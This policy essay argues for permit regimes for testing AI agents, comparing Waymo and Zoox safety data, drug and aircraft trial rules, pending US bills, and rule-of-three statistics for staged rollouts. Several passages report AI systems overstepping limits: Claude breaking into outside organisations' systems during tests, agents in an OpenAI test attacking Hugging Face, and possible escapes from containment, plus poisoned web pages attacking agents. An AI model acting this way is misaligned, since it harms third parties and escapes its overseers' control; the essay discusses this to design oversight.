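Waymo has the best evidence that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers. In 2025, a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison based on 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police crash records and traffic counts from the cities where Waymo operates. They left out motorways, where Waymo wasn't carrying the public, and corrected for unreported minor crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than estimated for human drivers, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, showed about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

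Waymo chose the method, and the correction for unreported crashes is an estimate. A study with the insurer Swiss Re avoided the need for that correction by counting liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo staff also took part in that study, but the choice of method does not easily explain such large gaps in the same direction across two different kinds of data.

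Deaths are too rare to show yet whether autonomous vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate of one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would cause one or two deaths over 127 million miles, so a low count could be luck. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that its vehicles have a lower rate.

Cathy Chase, who leads the group Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. That claim is too strong for Waymo but fair for Zoox, whose 105 demonstration vehicles would have covered less than four million miles in a year even if each had driven 100 miles a day. One company's safety record also isn't evidence that another company's software is safe.

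Crash rates don't include some problems that driverless cars cause for bystanders, such as when a car stops safely but in front of an ambulance. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts. The same month, NHTSA's head wrote of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

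The difference between Waymo's record and Cruise's is probably due more to the companies' engineering and management than to California's staged permits. Both companies passed through the same stages, and Waymo has also done well in Arizona, which requires much less. Staging did limit how many cars Cruise had on the road when its software failed, and it gave the state a permit to withdraw. Mandatory reporting also let outsiders check a company's claims against its crashes.

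### How close this comes to AI agents

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI agents because both depend on trained software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and many of the people they could hurt never chose to use them. Engineers usually retrain the cars' software centrally and send it to the whole fleet, so a single update can quickly introduce the same fault in every car. AI companies update their models in the same way.

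NHTSA's terms for Zoox show how a permit can allow frequent updates. Zoox could install new software versions without asking if they were at least as capable as the approved one. It needed permission to change where or under what conditions the vehicles drove, and NHTSA asked for at least 45 days to answer each request. For an AI agent, the equivalent of driving somewhere new would be access to a new kind of account or to strangers' computers. These terms don't prevent an update from making the software more dangerous on the same roads, which is why Zoox also had to keep reporting incidents.

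Limiting the number of test vehicles protects bystanders more than a similar limit on AI agents online would. Fifty cars can be in only fifty places at once, and remote staff can stop one that behaves oddly, but an agent can send a hundred emails before anyone has read the first.

The biggest difference is how people find out that something has gone wrong. A car crash usually leaves an injured person, a damaged car and often a police report, yet California still had to learn part of what Cruise's car had done from another agency. When Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during its tests, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

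## The case for testing only under a permit, and what the conditions would be

Regulators of aircraft, drugs and driverless cars let companies test products not yet shown to be safe, but impose conditions in return. The case for AI permits starts from that exchange. A test exposes people to an unmeasured risk, and the justification is that measuring it will protect many more people later. On that reasoning, the exemption should cover only the exposure needed to measure the risk, and it should end once the company has measured it or stopped trying to.

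A permit would require a company to say beforehand what it wants to learn, because otherwise nobody could tell when it had learned it. The company would also have to publish the result, because bystanders who carried part of the risk gain little from a finding that is kept private.

If people find a preview useful, as millions did with ChatGPT, that is a reason to offer it as a product, under the rules that apply to products.

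The harder problem is that general-purpose AI has few such rules to be exempt from. The FDA can set strict terms for a drug trial because a company can't sell the drug without one. An AI company choosing between a test permit with 28 conditions and a full release with none would choose the release. The EU's delayed deadlines already create this problem on a small scale by favouring companies that sell a hiring system early over companies that test one first. A test permit works only if full release also requires approval, or at least imposes duties that companies would want to postpone.

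### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that it would fit the most advanced AI models badly if it were simply copied from drug regulation.

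The product to be licensed is hard to define, because a model changes far more often than a drug. It is also unclear who should apply for the licence when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into an app. And while a trial can measure how often a drug damages the liver, nobody can put a reliable probability on some of the harms people fear from AI.

Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could overcome some of these problems with approval by learning from other AI rules and from better testing methods. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more favourable to approval. It proposes two approvals for the largest projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. It also recommends steps for governments to take "before approval regulation is brought to bear on frontier models".

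Most of these difficulties are stronger objections to certifying a model as safe than to permitting a test of it. Certification requires a standard of safety and a reliable way to measure it, while a regulator deciding whether to permit a test needs to know who could be hurt, how badly, and who can stop the test. Those questions are hard to answer for an agent on the open internet, but a regulator can often answer them by limiting what the agent can reach.

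### What the three bills would allow before approval

In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models. Federal politics then turned against regulation, and the state laws that passed mostly required companies to write and publish safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The incidents of July 2026 revived the idea of checks before release. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

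Three bills now before Congress or in draft would give a Commerce Department regulator the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The bills differ most in what a company could do before anyone approved its model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Schiff had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Because the approval comes at release, a company could apparently train a model, test it and have its own staff use it in their work before getting approval.

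The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would apply earlier. Government evaluators based inside the companies would test models before they were deployed, internally or externally, and the models would have to meet government standards. Before approval, a company could train and test a model but couldn't give it to its engineers as a working tool.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A company could release a model without prior approval unless the government intervened. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself.

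None of the three approvals would necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of a research model that OpenAI hadn't deployed and didn't plan to release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' messages in May. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whether or not those models are on sale.

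The bills may also share a gap with the California and New York laws. They all regulate models, so a company might be able to connect an approved model to people's email without a new application, unless the regulator treated the change as substantial.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a much higher threshold. It would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). An agent that leaked thousands of inboxes would probably not meet that threshold. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

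The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, and by then companies will probably have replaced every model they now sell.

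Penalties would also have to be large enough to deter companies. An earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have fined companies at least $1 million for each day they deployed a model in breach of the act's evaluation rules, according to ObjectSecurity, a software company. California's suit against OpenAI seeks far less for each violation.

### The terms in other fields

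The bills would mostly determine whether a company may deploy a model. They would do less to regulate how it may test one on a limited number of people, and other fields have the most experience with that kind of testing. The table compares those fields' rules with the terms of a typical preview. The aircraft and drug columns describe US research certificates and drug trials, and the road vehicle column mostly describes Zoox's 2025 demonstration exemption.

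| Condition | Aircraft | Drugs | Road vehicles | EU real-world testing | Typical AI preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes, with flights or time needed | Yes, in a protocol for each study | Yes, in the application | Yes, in a written plan | "Feedback" |
| Prior approval | FAA certificate | FDA has 30 days to object; ethics board approves | NHTSA exemption | National authority; silence for 30 days usually counts as approval | None |
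| Cap on exposure | Assigned test area | Number of people and highest dose | 50 vehicles at first, on listed roads | Set in the plan | Company decides |
| Consent | People aboard are told | Informed consent, with an emergency exception | Riders are told before boarding | Informed consent, with a police exception | User accepts the terms |
| Bystander protection | Flights over water or thinly populated land | Little, and seldom needed | Limits on roads and weather; remote staff can stop the car | Decisions must be reversible | Company's own safeguards |
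| Payment | No paying passengers, with few exceptions | Direct costs only, with FDA permission | No fares | No specific rule | Often part of a paid subscription |
| Incident reporting | Accidents, at once | 7 or 15 days | One business day | Serious incidents | Only very serious incidents, for the largest models |
| Power to stop | FAA can withdraw the certificate | FDA can order a clinical hold | California can suspend its permits | Authority can suspend the test | Mainly the company |
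| End date | Up to three years, renewable | Set by the protocol | Fixed date | Six months, extendable once | Usually none |
| Published results | Not required | Required for many later trials | Regulator publishes crash reports | Not required | Voluntary |

Publication is the weakest requirement in every permit system compared here, which is a problem if tests are justified by what they teach. Drug companies must post summary results for many trials after phase 1, but an aircraft maker can keep its flight data private. This secrecy does limited harm because the FAA sees much of the data when the company applies to certify the design. Without a similar approval for AI, people outside the company might never see what a preview found, so an AI permit would need a stricter publication rule than aviation has.

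### A permit for a browsing agent

Suppose a company has built an agent that reads pages and email, fills in forms and sends messages in the user's browser. A permit might, for example, let the company try it on 1,000 people, then 30,000, then 1,000,000, with each group using it for 60 days.

The permit would first have to define a serious event. The definition could include the agent leaking private data, spending money without authority, permanently destroying files, or entering a computer without permission. These would count whether the victim was the user or a stranger.

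Other terms would protect people outside the test. The agent could send at most five messages a day, and only to people its user already corresponds with. Each message would include a notice that an experimental agent sent it and an address for complaints. Even with these limits, 1,000 users could send 300,000 messages in 60 days, so the regulator would have to cap the total number of messages as well as the number of users.

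If none of the 1,000 users has a serious event, the company has learned less than it may seem. The formula used earlier for rare faults, applied in reverse, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate when none of *n* independent users has a serious event in the 60 days. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 1,000 users it gives a bound of about 3 in 1,000.

If a pilot with 1,000 users has no serious events, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%. That rate would mean 3,000 serious events among a million users, so the pilot doesn't justify opening the agent to that many people. Among 30,000 users, it would mean 90. If those 30,000 users also have no serious events, the bound falls to 0.01%, or 100 events among a million users.

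In general, a company that multiplies its users by *k* after a clean stage should prepare for up to 3*k* serious events in the next one. Tenfold steps would reduce that number to 30 but add another stage on the way to a million users. Doubling would reduce it to six but take ten steps. A regulator that sets the step size is deciding how many people to put at risk for the sake of speed, and it should say so.

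### When to stop

The permit would also need stopping rules, written before anyone joined. Whether the agent had 1,000 users or 30,000, any serious event could pause it for everybody, including current users, until the company found the cause and the regulator agreed to a restart. The protocol for the Rennes drug trial lacked such a rule.

A rule this strict will sometimes stop a good agent. Suppose the regulator would accept one serious event per 100,000 users. An agent with exactly that rate would have a 1% chance of a pause among 1,000 users and a 26% chance among 30,000. Among a million users, it would have about ten serious events, so a pause would be almost certain.

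The largest stage therefore needs a limit on the number of events instead. If the permit ended the test at the sixteenth event, about 5% of tests of agents with the acceptable rate would end early. An agent three times as dangerous would typically reach sixteen events about halfway through the test. A death, or one failure that hurt many people, should still stop the test at once.

The count matters more because the company can't yet know whether its agent meets the target. Bringing the upper bound down to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 users without a serious event, and the company has tested only 30,000 when it starts the largest stage. It should therefore admit the million users in batches rather than all at once.

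A company also should not be allowed to disregard an event by announcing a repair. One event among 30,000 users raises the upper bound on the event rate from 0.01% to about 0.016%, and the repaired agent is a different agent, so the company would need to run that stage again.

New powers also need to be introduced in stages. If the agent asked for approval before each message during the 1,000-user stage and acted alone in the next, a clean record from the earlier stage would be little help in predicting problems in the later one. Payments should be tested with 1,000 people first, no matter how many already use the agent to read email.

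### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes that every event is counted, but the company can count only those that somebody noticed. If monitoring catches half of them, the upper bound after a stage with no recorded events doubles, from 0.3% to 0.6% for 1,000 users. Half may be optimistic for harm to outsiders, since two organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. The company could check its monitoring by staging harmless incidents and seeing how many its staff found.

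Attackers are a bigger problem, because they may wait until the agent is popular. A trial with ordinary users, however long it ran without incident, would not have revealed how poorly Anthropic's 2025 safeguards coped with harder attacks. Before each expansion, the permit could require outside experts who hadn't helped build the defences to try new attacks.

Users aren't independent either. Suppose the 1,000 testers work at 20 companies, and whether an attack succeeds depends entirely on each company's email settings. The test then has closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000, and the upper bound is about 14%. A single poisoned web page could also reach thousands of users on the same afternoon. Recruiting testers widely can reduce the first problem, but only limits on what the agent can do will reduce the damage from a poisoned page.

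Strictly, *n* goes back to zero whenever the company changes the model. Resetting it for every security patch would be unreasonable, but never resetting it would let a company test one agent and release another. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model could help to sort minor changes from major ones, though it works less well for agents that act in a changing environment.

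The count may miss the worst failures. If one user in ten million will trigger a catastrophe, a test on a million people has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. The rule also treats every event alike, so a stolen password and an attack on a hospital each add one to the total. For catastrophic harms, the number of satisfied users is almost irrelevant, so a regulator has to rely on evidence about what the model can do and on barriers that keep it away from dangerous systems.

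### Objections to permits

A regulator might not have the staff to judge any of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, warns that an approval requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", referring to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The institute adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading laboratories. That industry may grow anyway, because the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim and colleagues report.

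A regulator could review applications from five laboratories, but thousands of companies build agents on the laboratories' models. If it had to approve each company, it would either fall behind or stop reading the applications. It could instead accept a simple notice for small tests and focus on reviewing plans to expand them. If the regulator didn't respond within 30 days, a test on 1,000 users might be approved automatically, while a test on a million would still need explicit approval. A backlog would then delay large releases without blocking small experiments.

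Delay is a real drawback of requiring a permit. Three 30-day reviews and two 60-day stages would take 210 days before the agent could start admitting its million users. Anthropic took less than four months to move from 1,000 testers to every paid plan. If the regulator followed the data as it arrived and took a week over each later review, the total would fall to 164 days. People would still wait longer for a useful tool, and for software that finds security holes, the wait could leave them exposed to criminals. A permit should therefore let urgent repairs go out immediately, with notice afterwards, and it could give defenders early access.

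Large companies can bear such costs more easily than small ones, which may be one reason to distrust them when they ask for licences. To avoid putting small companies at a disadvantage, the July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model by the computing power used in training and placed its higher tiers of duties on developers that spend heavily on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Its supporters said this would let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

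Spending is a sensible threshold for rules on training very capable models, but it works badly for agents, because a five-person start-up can rent a powerful model and connect it to a million inboxes. A threshold based on what the agent can reach would cover that start-up without burdening a large company that is testing a new voice for its chatbot. The regulator could also spare start-ups some work by accepting tests that the model's developer has already done.

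Industry also worries about exposing its secrets through audits and data sharing, which is why the trade group NetChoice objected to the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Drug regulators keep manufacturing details confidential, and an AI regulator could do the same while publishing each test's purpose, number of users, serious events and result. The regulator would also have to be open about its own decisions. The government never published how it chose customers for GPT-5.6, and companies would be right to distrust a permit office that did the same.

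A company might instead move its tests abroad, but if the permit requirement depended on where the users were, it would still need a permit to admit Americans. Many companies accept EU rules for the same reason. But an agent tested entirely in another country could still harm American bystanders, for example by breaking into a computer in Ohio. National permits can't solve this without agreements between governments, and at present the only remedy may be to hold the company liable after the damage is done.

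Open weights are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can then limit it to 1,000 users, pause it after an accident or make people install a repair. The developer could run the early stages of testing on its own servers and seek separate permission to publish the weights later. Publication is irreversible, so permission should depend on what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. A US permit would not cover weights that a company elsewhere had already released, so refusing permission protects people only while no similar model is available. Refusal would also prevent researchers from studying the model for themselves, which is a strong reason not to apply this rule to weak models.

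### Public previews, internal tests and academic work

Most public chatbots don't need a full permit. For a model without dangerous abilities that only talks to its user, a company could file a notice with a research question and an end date, report serious harm, and publish what it learned. Full permits make more sense for agents that can spend money, send messages or change other people's data. Neither a notice nor a permit should protect the company from lawsuits, because a regulator that approves a test on 1,000 people hasn't consented on behalf of anyone outside the test, such as a stranger whose files the agent deletes.

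Internal tests need almost the opposite conditions. A hacking test has no customers to count and no one to ask for consent. Approving each run would be impractical, since Anthropic alone reviewed 141,006 runs. A regulator could instead approve the test facility after checking its containment, monitoring and stop controls, and inspect it again after any major change. If a system escaped, the company would have about a day to tell the victims and the regulator. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could do much of this work if the law covered tests as well as deployment.

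University researchers should rarely need a permit. Publishing a small model with a paper exposes few people to much danger, and requiring a permit would delay the researchers with the least money for lawyers. When researchers try an agent on volunteers, an ethics board usually reviews the study already, and it could also ask whom the agent might contact or harm outside the study. Only work with a very capable model, or with an agent that can act freely on other people's accounts, would need the regulator's approval. Outsiders who look for faults in released systems shouldn't even have to notify the regulator, since a permit would let officials choose a company's critics. They need the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024.
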